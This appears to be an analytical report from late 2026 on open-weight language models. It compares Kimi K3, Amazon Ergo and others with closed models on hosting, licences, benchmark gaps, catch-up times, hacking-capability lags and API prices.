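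K3's file is almost 200 times as large as LLaMA-13B's, but K3 needs only eight times as much computation per token. Most of the expense is therefore memory, which many users can share. One person would leave three H100 servers idle most of the time, whereas a host can load the weights once and serve many customers. With K3 loaded, the three servers have 360 GB of memory left, enough for about twelve agents that have each filled the million-token window, or for many more with shorter texts. In 2023 hobbyists could run a leaked model on their own, but few people can use K3 without a host or an employer that owns the machines.

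Running K3 requires software that supports its unusual layers, as well as enough memory. *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS* (2026) found in August that customers could not load K3, GLM-5.2 or three other leading open models into Amazon's service for importing their own models, because Amazon had not put the models' designs on its list, not because of their size. Ergo runs in the two most common programs for serving open models, but Amazon tuned it for its own chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), thought it unclear how easily customers could run it elsewhere at first. Gillin's *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (2026) reports that Amazon's own service generates more than 400 tokens a second with Ergo, and 2,200 with an added processor. Huawei announced support for K3.1 Pro on two of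 its chip systems, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so companies that cannot buy Nvidia's chips also have a way to run it.

### Service first, weights later

DeepSeek released R1's weights the day it launched the model. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July only through its own apps and API, and released the weights on 27 July. It launched K3.1 Pro as a service on 24 October and released the weights on 4 November. The delay was eleven days each time, give or take a day for time zones.

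Moonshot explained in its launch post that it was working with hosting partners and open-source maintainers to make the release reliable. They needed time to prepare because the model was so unusual. The delay also made Moonshot the only seller for eleven days, when interest in the model was greatest.

The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* reports that demand surged within 48 hours of K3's launch and that Moonshot paused new subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity. Moonshot had not yet released the weights, so no other company could serve the customers it turned away. By the day of the release, seven hosts were offering K3 on OpenRouter. This is good evidence that open weights can relieve a developer's shortage, because other companies can run the model on their own chips. It is weaker evidence of how much capacity they added, because some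 of those hosts may have run only a few servers.

### Reading the licences

Moonshot used the MIT License for K2 in July 2025, with one addition. As Willison (2026) quotes it, a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2". K2.6 still had a modified MIT License. For K3, Moonshot dropped the MIT name, kept the display rule, and began requiring large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement.

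The $20 million limit for hosts applies to a full year's revenue, including revenue unrelated to K3, whereas the display rule uses $20 million a month. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the host limit "comically low" and notes that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. A company over the limit needs the agreement even to use K3 in a product that is not a hosting service.

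The clause doesn't apply to most other businesses. Moonshot AI defines a hosting business as one that gives others direct access to a language model, with real control over its inputs, settings or training data. This excludes firms that build K3 into one feature of an accounting program and firms that only pass requests on to someone else's servers. Both rules also exempt customers who reach the model through Moonshot or a partner it has certified. Moonshot can therefore let outside hosts add capacity while still deciding which large ones do so and on what terms. K3.1 Pro has its own licence, with the same $20 million limit for hosting businesses.

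Amazon wrote its own licence for Ergo too. According to Gillin, it lets organisations run, modify and redistribute the model for free, including in commercial products, if they follow an acceptable use policy. KIberblick considers the licence generous but not open source. Amazon doesn't need to charge for Ergo because it rents out the machines on which many customers will run it. Meta was in a similar position in 2024.

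### Parity on a public test and a private one

Amazon (2026) published one of the widest comparisons of open and closed agent models. It tested the models on public benchmarks and on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, ranging from retail to chip design. Amazon kept these internal tasks out of Ergo's training, and other developers could not have trained on them unless Amazon's data had leaked.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.8 |
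|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 60.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 65.2 | 58.3 | 20.8 |
| ProgramBench (public) | 24.1 | 23.5 | 14.8 | 68.8 | 54.8 | 21.7 |
| Amazon's software tasks (private) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 44.3 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 40.8 |
| Amazon's longest tasks (private) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 9.7 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 5.7 |

Amazon ran nearly all of these tests itself, including those of K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE and on its private software tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 6.6 points higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE but 26.7 points lower on the private tasks. Judging by DeepSWE alone, the best open model would seem to have overtaken one of the best closed ones.

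The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as whether the test is secret. K3.1 Pro is close to the closed models on DeepSWE and command-line work, but far behind when it has to build something large. Training may also play a part, because developers know what DeepSWE's problems look like and can collect similar ones, even if they never use the test itself. But ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a whole program, is also public, and K3.1 Pro was even further behind on it. Moonshot's own figures at launch showed a similar gap on that benchmark, 31.5 to 65.0.

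Amazon's longest tasks roughly fit that explanation. Suppose each one is like several ordinary tasks in a row, and failing any of them fails the whole. Opus 5.5 scored 85.3% on the ordinary tasks and 60.1% on the longest, so a long task would equal about 3.2 ordinary ones, since 0.853^3.2 ≈ 0.60. For K3.1 Pro, the same calculation predicts 0.586^3.2 ≈ 18%, and it scored 13.1%. The calculation fails for the closed Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 72.6% against a predicted 46%. Still, a moderate difference in reliability can account for much of the large gap on long tasks.

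The results for office work are more even. On AutomationBench-AA, for which Amazon used an independent leaderboard, K3.1 Pro scored 73.3 and Opus 5.5 scored 69.5. On Briefcase-AA, another independent test, Opus 5.5 was rated 1,797 and K3.1 Pro 1,672. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 125-point lead means Opus's work should win about two in three comparisons.

Amazon, which has an interest in the results, chose the private tasks. Ergo came first among open models on them, although K3.1 Pro beat it on most of the public tests and on the Artificial Analysis index. Even without using the test data, Ergo's developers may have tailored it to the kind of work Amazon does. KIberblick also points out that Amazon left DeepSeek's models out of the comparison. Ergo's lead over K3.1 Pro therefore needs independent confirmation. The closed models' large lead is more credible because it makes Ergo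 look worse, though Amazon also sells access to Claude and owns part of Anthropic. Peter DeSantis, the Amazon executive who presented Ergo, admitted that it was "not quite as good as the latest generation of closed-weight models".

DeSantis added that Ergo was ahead of the best models of a few months earlier. Results on the private tasks support the same claim about K3.1 Pro, which scored 58.6, compared with 55.3 for GPT-5.5 and 40.8 for Opus 4.8. Those two were among the strongest closed models when Moonshot launched K3 in July.

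## How long open models take to catch up

When Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, it was 71 days behind closed models by one published measure, over a year behind by another, and 19.7 months by a third. All three figures can be right because they are based on different closed models or different tests.

### Three figures for one release

Raschka looked for the first closed model to score at least as high as Llama 3.1 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The gap between the two releases was 71 days. Llama 3.1 came out on 23 July 2024, so the closed model came out on 13 May, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o.

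Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* Llama 3.1 matched it 13 months after the release of the earliest GPT-4 version available for testing, which dates from 13 June 2023. The gap is 16 months when measured from GPT-4's launch in March 2023.

Cloutier and colleagues measured their 19.7 months from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. At that time, GPT-3.5 was the closed model that open models had to match.

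Raschka's and Cloutier's figures differ mainly because 71 days is a lag at release and 19.7 months is a catch-up time. Llama 3.1 surpassed GPT-3.5. Epoch AI puts it at 129.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with 117.9 for a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, 121.8 for the June 2023 GPT-4 and 128.9 for the first GPT-4o.

The WeirdML figure is also a lag, but it is about six times Raschka's because the tests differ. Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4o on the broader index, but on WeirdML it only matched GPT-4, which Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already far surpassed.

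### Two series with different trends

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods and give a catch-up time for each:

| Period | First closed model | Open model that caught up | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 19.7 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
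| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

Each time is about half the one before, and Cloutier and colleagues call the trend remarkably consistent. Raschka's lags at release show nothing like it:

| Open model | Weights released | Lag at release | Closed model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
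| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

Raschka names the closed models for the last two, and the others can be identified from their release dates. Ergo was not the best open model when it came out, so its 175-day lag reflects how far behind Amazon was more than how far behind open models were in general. Without Ergo, the lag rises from 71 days to 130 and then falls to 64.

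The lags for the two Kimi models include the roughly eleven days when Moonshot sold each one as a service before releasing its weights. A lag also keeps growing until a better open model appears. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. The best closed model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index, compared with 337 for K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo.

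Lags at release do seem to shrink on another index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Using it, yaroslavvb measured lags for the 23 open models, out of 324, that had beaten every earlier open model. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. But the peak is doubtful because it comes from matching V3 with Claude 3 Opus, whereas V3 was almost level with the newer GPT-4o on Cloutier and colleagues' composite. On the ECI, the first closed model to score as high as V3 was o1-preview, released only 3.4 months earlier. The Artificial Analysis index is built from today's hard tests, on which older models all score low, so small differences between them can change a lag by many months.

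The ECI gives yet another pattern, in which the lag has grown. Applying the formula for lag at release to Epoch AI's published scores gives 33 days for Llama 3.1, 34 for R1 and 153 for Kimi K2.6. The figure for Llama 3.1 is about half of Raschka's because the model scored 0.14 points above GPT-4o, so the first closed model to match it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024. That 0.14-point difference is well within the margin of error.

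### Did nothing match GPT-3.5 before Llama 3.1?

The halving trend has only three points, and the first depends on the claim that no open model matched GPT-3.5 until July 2024. But Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B roughly matched GPT-3.5 in December 2023. Epoch AI scores Mixtral at 117.7, between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 117.9 and 114.2. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from April 2024, scored 122.7, clearly above both.

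The four tests in the composite for this period were GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and a harder version of MMLU. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found that both open and closed models had effectively solved GSM8K within 16 months of GPT-3.5's December 2022 result, or by about April 2024. Mixtral may still have fallen short on the other three tests. But Llama 3.1 beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on the composite by 10 points, so a somewhat weaker model could have passed GPT-3.5 earlier. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of a few models to represent each period is subjective. Including Llama 3 70B would probably have shortened the measured lag by three months.

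The start date is also a problem. The count begins with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but Cloutier and colleagues tested a fixed version of GPT-3.5 Turbo through the API. The two GPT-3.5 Turbo versions in Epoch AI's table date from November 2023 and January 2024. If the researchers used one of those, they measured how long it took to match a model that did not exist on the start date.

The first catch-up time is 12.4 months if Mixtral is the model that caught up, and 16.6 months if it is Llama 3 70B. With Llama 3 70B, the catch-up times are 16.6, 8.5 and 4.8 months, so they come close to halving at each step. With Mixtral, the first drop, from 12.4 to 8.5 months, is only about a third.

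The catch-up times for the later periods depend on similar choices. R1 already scored higher than o1-preview on the ECI, which would make the catch-up time for reasoning 4.3 months instead of 8.5. On WeirdML, however, no open model had matched o1-preview after 11 months. For agents, Cloutier and colleagues started with Opus 4.5 because most experts date the period from it, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released less than three weeks later, did better on their tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. With that figure, the last drop in catch-up time is from 8.5 months to 6, again about a third.

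These are the shortest and longest estimates for each advance, including GPT-3:

| Closed model | Shortest estimate | Longest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2020 | 23 months (OPT-175B) | 32 months (LLaMA-13B) |
| GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 12 months (Mixtral 8x7B) | 20 months (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 14 months (DeepSeek-V2) | 16 months (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 4 months (R1) | over 11 months (no match on WeirdML) |
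| First agent models, late 2025 | 5 months (Kimi K2.6, with Opus 4.5) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, with GPT-5.2) |

Catch-up times fell a great deal between GPT-3 and o1, whichever column one uses, but it is much less clear that they have fallen since. The shortest estimate for agents is slightly longer than the shortest for reasoning, and nobody has run a test like WeirdML for the whole agent period.

More frequent closed releases may also explain part of the fall in catch-up times. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the leading closed models came out every 213 days on average in the scaling period, every 120 days in the reasoning period and every 51 days in the agent period. Dividing their catch-up times by these intervals gives 2.8, 2.2 and 2.9 releases, so open models caught up in fewer months but after roughly the same number of closed releases. If developers divide their progress into smaller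 steps, the first model of a new kind is easier to match.

### Epoch AI's daily comparison

Epoch AI avoids choosing a first model for each period. Its May 2026 study took every day from 1 January to 28 May and found the open model with the highest ECI score so far. It then calculated:

gap on a given day = that day − the last day when the best closed model was not significantly better than this open model

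Epoch AI tested for significance because each ECI score is an estimate from a limited set of benchmark results. It used a bootstrap, drawing a new set of results at random from the real ones, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and then recalculating every model's score. It repeated this many times and treated an open model as having plausibly caught up with an earlier closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the trials.

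Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. GPT-5 Pro had the best closed score, 150.2, until Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5 on 18 November 2025. If an open model must outscore a closed one to catch up with it, the gap was about five months when K2.6 was released. By 28 May it had grown to over six months, because no open model had scored higher than K2.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro had come out in April but did not yet have an ECI score.

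The 5% rule shortens the gap. Suppose K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2, December) in 5% of the trials but beat Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3, 5 February) in fewer. The gap on K2.6's release day would then be only two and a half months. The published margins of error overlap for all these models, but that is not enough to determine which ones K2.6 plausibly matched, because Epoch AI compares two models within the same trial, where leaving out a hard test can raise or lower both scores together.

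Over the whole period, the average gap was four months under the 5% rule and six months when the open model had to score higher. The 5% rule therefore favors open models, especially those with few test results, because their scores are the least certain. The average gap in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

An earlier Epoch AI study, from October 2025, found an average delay of three months since January 2023. The increase to four is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, because the earlier figure was 3.5 months before rounding, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and was averaged over levels of ability instead of over days. The earlier study also counted near misses, so DeepSeek-V2 counted as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 to GPT-4's 126.

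The gap also varied widely around the average. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. The gap in October 2025 probably looked wider than it was, because several new open models had no ECI score yet. In the May 2026 table, Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model from July 2025 scores 145.8, well above the 142.2 of R1-0528, the best open model in the earlier table.

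### Public and private tests

The May 2026 LessWrong post that put R1 4.3 months behind o1-preview compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. For most benchmarks, the researchers set thresholds at every 5% of the score and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one, which gave about 110 measurements. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. The halving trend differs from this pattern partly because Cloutier and colleagues count R1-0528, not R1, as the model that caught up with o1-preview.

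The researchers suspect that open developers do not fully remove test questions from their training data, or adjust their models to do well on known tests. They also think large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. They expect the gap to be even larger in real work, though they call this speculation.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes how developers can keep up on a benchmark without leaked questions. Leading American developers pay very high prices for new training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. Developers that follow them, often in China, buy such environments later at a steep discount. The Chinese developers can keep up on a benchmark if someone can build an environment that resembles it. He expects them to struggle more in accounting, law and health care, which have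 far less public data than code does.

Lambert thinks that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want people to see them as close behind. But he rejects the idea that this explains their success, and considers their models strong. Users do notice that the models are less robust. For example, users have to clear an agent's accumulated text and start again more often. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite score, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

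The LessWrong figures have several weaknesses:

- Many of the older scores come from the developers themselves. Only six of the 17 benchmarks have scores that one independent tester produced for every model in a comparable way. Three are public (GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests) and three are private (WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons).
- Few benchmarks have tested every important model, so someone had to judge whether the first recorded model to cross a threshold was really the first. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgments, and the researchers overruled it only to accept more data.
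- Testers usually run more closed models than open ones. Some model will cross a threshold early by luck, and with more attempts that model is more likely to be closed.
- Some closed developers may have had an advantage on the "private" tests. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, and the ARC tests send questions through the companies' APIs.

The last two weaknesses would make open models look further behind than they are. The kind of test also matters, but all three benchmarks that the researchers classed as reasoning are private, so the data cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of the task. Amazon's comparison had the same problem. The private figure of 8 to 10 months is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work, but it is not evidence that half of that lag comes from tuning models to public tests.

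### Estimates for hacking and other skills

Governments are particularly interested in how soon open models match closed ones at hacking, because developers cannot monitor or withdraw a downloaded copy. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published its first analysis of the question, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

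The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that the model has to break into by itself. One network requires 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert 20 hours, AISI estimates. In ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

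Open models therefore seem further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, much as they were in Amazon's software tests. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and it cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a later estimate, from October 2026. On a version of the ECI restricted to hacking tests, the best open model at the time, GLM 5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind closed models. This does not show that the gap had widened since July, because the tests were different and AISI's range already included 6 to 7 months.

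These estimates do not show how soon open models will match the closed models of April 2026. That month, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has recorded, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest American closed models.

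AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put the general delay for open models at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. Epoch AI found a similar delay, about seven months, on its test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and at that rate a seven-month delay can mean a large difference in ability.

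### Poor hosting and unreleased models

People who run private tests often use outside hosts that promise not to store data, instead of the developer's own service, to keep their questions secret. If a host runs an open model incorrectly, the gap can look larger than it is, especially on private tests. Cloutier and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by running open models themselves, with the software, hardware and settings in use when each model came out. AISI did not use the developers' own services either, and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to get the most out of them.

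A lag measured from public releases leaves out the time a developer has a closed model before letting people use it, as Raschka and Epoch AI both acknowledge. This makes open models look closer behind than they are. GPT-4 launched 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 almost two years before anyone could download a comparable model, Llama 3.1 405B, though the launch dates are only 16 months apart.

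Cloutier and colleagues mention this delay to answer the objection that open developers are catching up faster only because closed developers now spend longer on safety tests. Assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, they calculate that the company waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5, about half as long as OpenAI waited with GPT-4. Adding 114 days would raise Ergo's lag from 175 days to 289, or nine and a half months. That is an upper estimate of the difference between the developers, since Amazon must also have finished training Ergo some time before releasing it.

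## What open releases changed in price, hardware and use

Until an open model catches up, only the closed developer and its partners can sell a new capability, and they set the price. After that, anyone with enough chips can compete with them. The table compares launch prices per million tokens for closed models and the open models that matched them or came close. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists the prices of o1-preview, R1, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Meta did not sell access to Llama 3.1, so the table gives that model's price at one of the cheaper hosts.

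| Closed model | Input / output | Open model | Input / output | Open output price as share of closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 / $60 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | $3 / $3 | 5% |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | $15 / $60 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | $0.55 / $2.19 | 4% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | $10 / $50 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | $3 / $15 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | $10 / $50 | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | $1 / $3 | 6% |

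Some of these discounts are smaller when compared with other models on sale at the time. When Llama 3.1 came out, OpenAI was already selling GPT-4o, a better model than GPT-4, for $5 and $15. Kimi K3 cost about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it cost more than the open GLM-5.2 ($1.40 and $4.40) and xAI's closed Grok 4.5 ($2 and $6), which were both slightly weaker. R1 is the clearest case of a sharp price drop, since even o1-mini, OpenAI's cheaper reasoning model, cost $3 and $12.

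Ergo's low price is partly a business strategy. *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (Fried, 2026) describes the release as Amazon joining a race to sell businesses far cheaper AI. Competition between hosts has so far lowered the price only slightly further. Two days after the release, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine hosts, and the cheapest charged $0.90 and $2.70, 10% less than Amazon. Most hosts of K3 had also copied Moonshot's price.

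### How much of the fall came from open models

Mozilla found in its September 2026 report that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model, a blend of input and output prices, fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. The July edition had put the fall at 50-fold, from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*.

The $20 starting price is doubtful because GPT-4 was not yet on sale 45 months before September 2026. It matches what OpenAI charged in late 2022 for text-davinci-003, the tuned descendant of GPT-3 that the Alpaca group used. GPT-4 itself cost $37.50 per million tokens at launch, assuming three input tokens for every output token. If the September edition kept the $20 start, its latest price is about $0.33, and the price has fallen more than 110-fold since GPT-4's launch. Mozilla has therefore probably understated the drop.

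Mozilla attributes the fall in prices largely to open releases. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* instead credits competition and efficiency for a fall of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

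Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes of falling prices. They calculated the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest market price per token. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones. They did this for all models and again for open models alone. They reasoned that many hosts compete to sell the same open model, which keeps its price close to the cost of the chips, so a fall in that price mostly reflects cheaper computation. Closed developers can also lower prices by cutting their profit margins.

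| Factor by which cost fell each year, April 2024 to November 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME exams |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open models only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Part due to cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Part due to better methods | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Remainder, attributed to competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The first row is the product of the last three factors, apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, competition accounts for about 9% of the fall on GPQA Diamond and 37% on the mock exams. The margins of error are wide enough that its true contribution could be anywhere from zero to well over half.

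Even an exact figure would not isolate the effect of open releases. The calculation groups competition among closed developers with pressure from open models. On the other hand, it counts a method's effect as efficiency even when developers learned the method from an open release, as many did with DeepSeek's designs.

The timing of price cuts gives limited evidence about whether open releases caused them. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level output from $60 per million tokens to $30 with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and to $15 with GPT-4o in May 2024, before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. Five days before Meta's release, OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, to compete with small closed models from Google and Anthropic. Open models had more influence in China, where DeepSeek released V2 at a very low price in May 2024. Alibaba, Baidu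 and Tencent cut their prices within weeks, in one case by 97%. In June 2025, two weeks after DeepSeek released R1-0528, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, though it attributed the cut to more efficient serving.

Efficiency gains probably explain most of the long-run fall in prices, and competition among closed developers probably explains much of the early drop for GPT-4-level models. The effect of open releases is easiest to see in the Chinese price war and in the price of reasoning models.

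### DeepSeek's price rise

In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its API prices, which Mozilla calls the first rise in an open model's list price. V4 Pro's new prices took effect on 17 August, Beijing time, and are twice as high during working hours (9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00) as at other times, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek不再白菜价*).

| V4 Pro, yuan per million tokens | Before | Peak hours | Other hours |
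|---|---|---|---|
| Input already stored from an earlier request | 0.025 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| New input | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Output | 6 | 27 | 13.5 |

*DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) gives a peak price of $1.32 per million tokens, up from $0.28. These prices are too low for V4 Pro's output, so they presumably refer to the smaller V4 Flash.

The cost of running agents rose more than output prices did, because agents resend so much stored text. A coding step with 400,000 stored tokens, 4,000 new ones and 1,000 tokens of output used to cost 0.028 yuan and now costs 0.183 yuan at peak hours, 6.5 times as much.

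DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate its computing resources more sensibly. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Customers can take an open model to another host, which tends to keep the price near the cost of running the model. But other hosts need the same scarce chips, so that cost can rise.

### The cost of a finished task

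Reasoning models write far more tokens per answer than other models, so their answers can be expensive even when the price per token is low. R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an average AIME question, which cost 2.6 cents at its launch price. GPT-4o would have cost 1 cent per question if it answered in 1,000 tokens, although its price per token was more than four times R1's. But R1 got 79.8% of the questions right and GPT-4o got 9.3%, so a correct answer cost about 3.3 cents from R1 and would have cost about 11 cents from GPT-4o. The same 12,000 tokens would have cost 72 cents at o1-preview's price.

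The same problem affects comparisons between reasoning models. Taboga compares the cost of running every test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index:

| Model | Output price per million | Cost of the full index | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (open) | $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
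| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6 | $640 | 52 |

K3's output price was half GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the full run cost only 29% less. K3 generated about 130 million tokens, roughly twice the median for other models, and was the slowest of the six models.

Failed attempts also cost money. In Amazon's tests on its private software tasks, Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task and solved 65.4% of them, while Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $1.58 and solved 58.6%. Ergo was 11% cheaper per task attempted and 20% cheaper per task solved, at $2.16 compared with $2.70.

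For some work, paying more does not buy better results. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 26 models on a benchmark of cyber-threat work. With a limit of 300 messages, the open-weight GLM-5.3-flash scored highest, and its run cost $2. With a limit of 70, Kimi K3 scored highest, and its run cost $27, but its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was well within the margin of error.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Open models offered the best value at low and medium cost, but the highest scores mostly came from closed models.

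### One graphics card or one server

Mozilla's ranking for September 2026 shows how much performance users give up by running a model on smaller machines. The leading closed model scored about 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Hardware | Points below the leader | Models that run on it |
|---|---|---|
| One graphics card | 23 | Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| One server | 10 | Ergo at 4 bits, with eight H200s |
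| Several H100 servers | 3 | Kimi K3 |

The models in the last column are examples, and those in the first two rows may not be the ones Mozilla scored. ModemGuides' *Best Open-Source LLMs of April 2026 + Hardware Needed* (2026) recommends Google's Gemma 4 26B for machines with 16 GB of memory and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for a graphics card with 24 GB or a Mac with 32 GB.

Epoch AI estimates that frontier performance takes 6 to 12 months to reach models that can run on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500. The estimate uses data through August 2025. In one of its comparisons, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 in July 2025 on the Artificial Analysis index of the time, just above the 52 of OpenAI's o1, which came out almost eight months earlier, in December 2024.

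Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer. The estimate also predates most of the agent models. A small model can match an older one on short questions but fall well behind on long tasks. Mozilla's 23-point gap cannot be converted into months.

### Renting a server or paying by the token

A company that wants to use Ergo can rent a server or pay a host. The two cost the same when:

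tokens processed per hour = hourly rent / API price per token

Suppose eight H200 chips rent for $3 an hour each, or $24 in total, and the company sends three input tokens for every output token. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, an average of $1.50 per million, so renting the server costs the same as using Amazon at 16 million tokens an hour. A quarter of those are output tokens, or about 1,100 a second. If each agent writes 60 tokens a second, the company needs 19 agents running continuously to break even. If the agents run only 176 hours a month but the company rents the server all month, it needs 77 agents.

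Amazon's heavy discount on stored input raises the break-even point further for agents. *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) reports that in one test, running Ergo privately cost about twice as much as using Amazon's hosted service. It prices a suitable server at $400,000 to $500,000. The midpoint of that range would cover about 26 months of rent at $24 an hour, but buying also adds electricity and staff costs.

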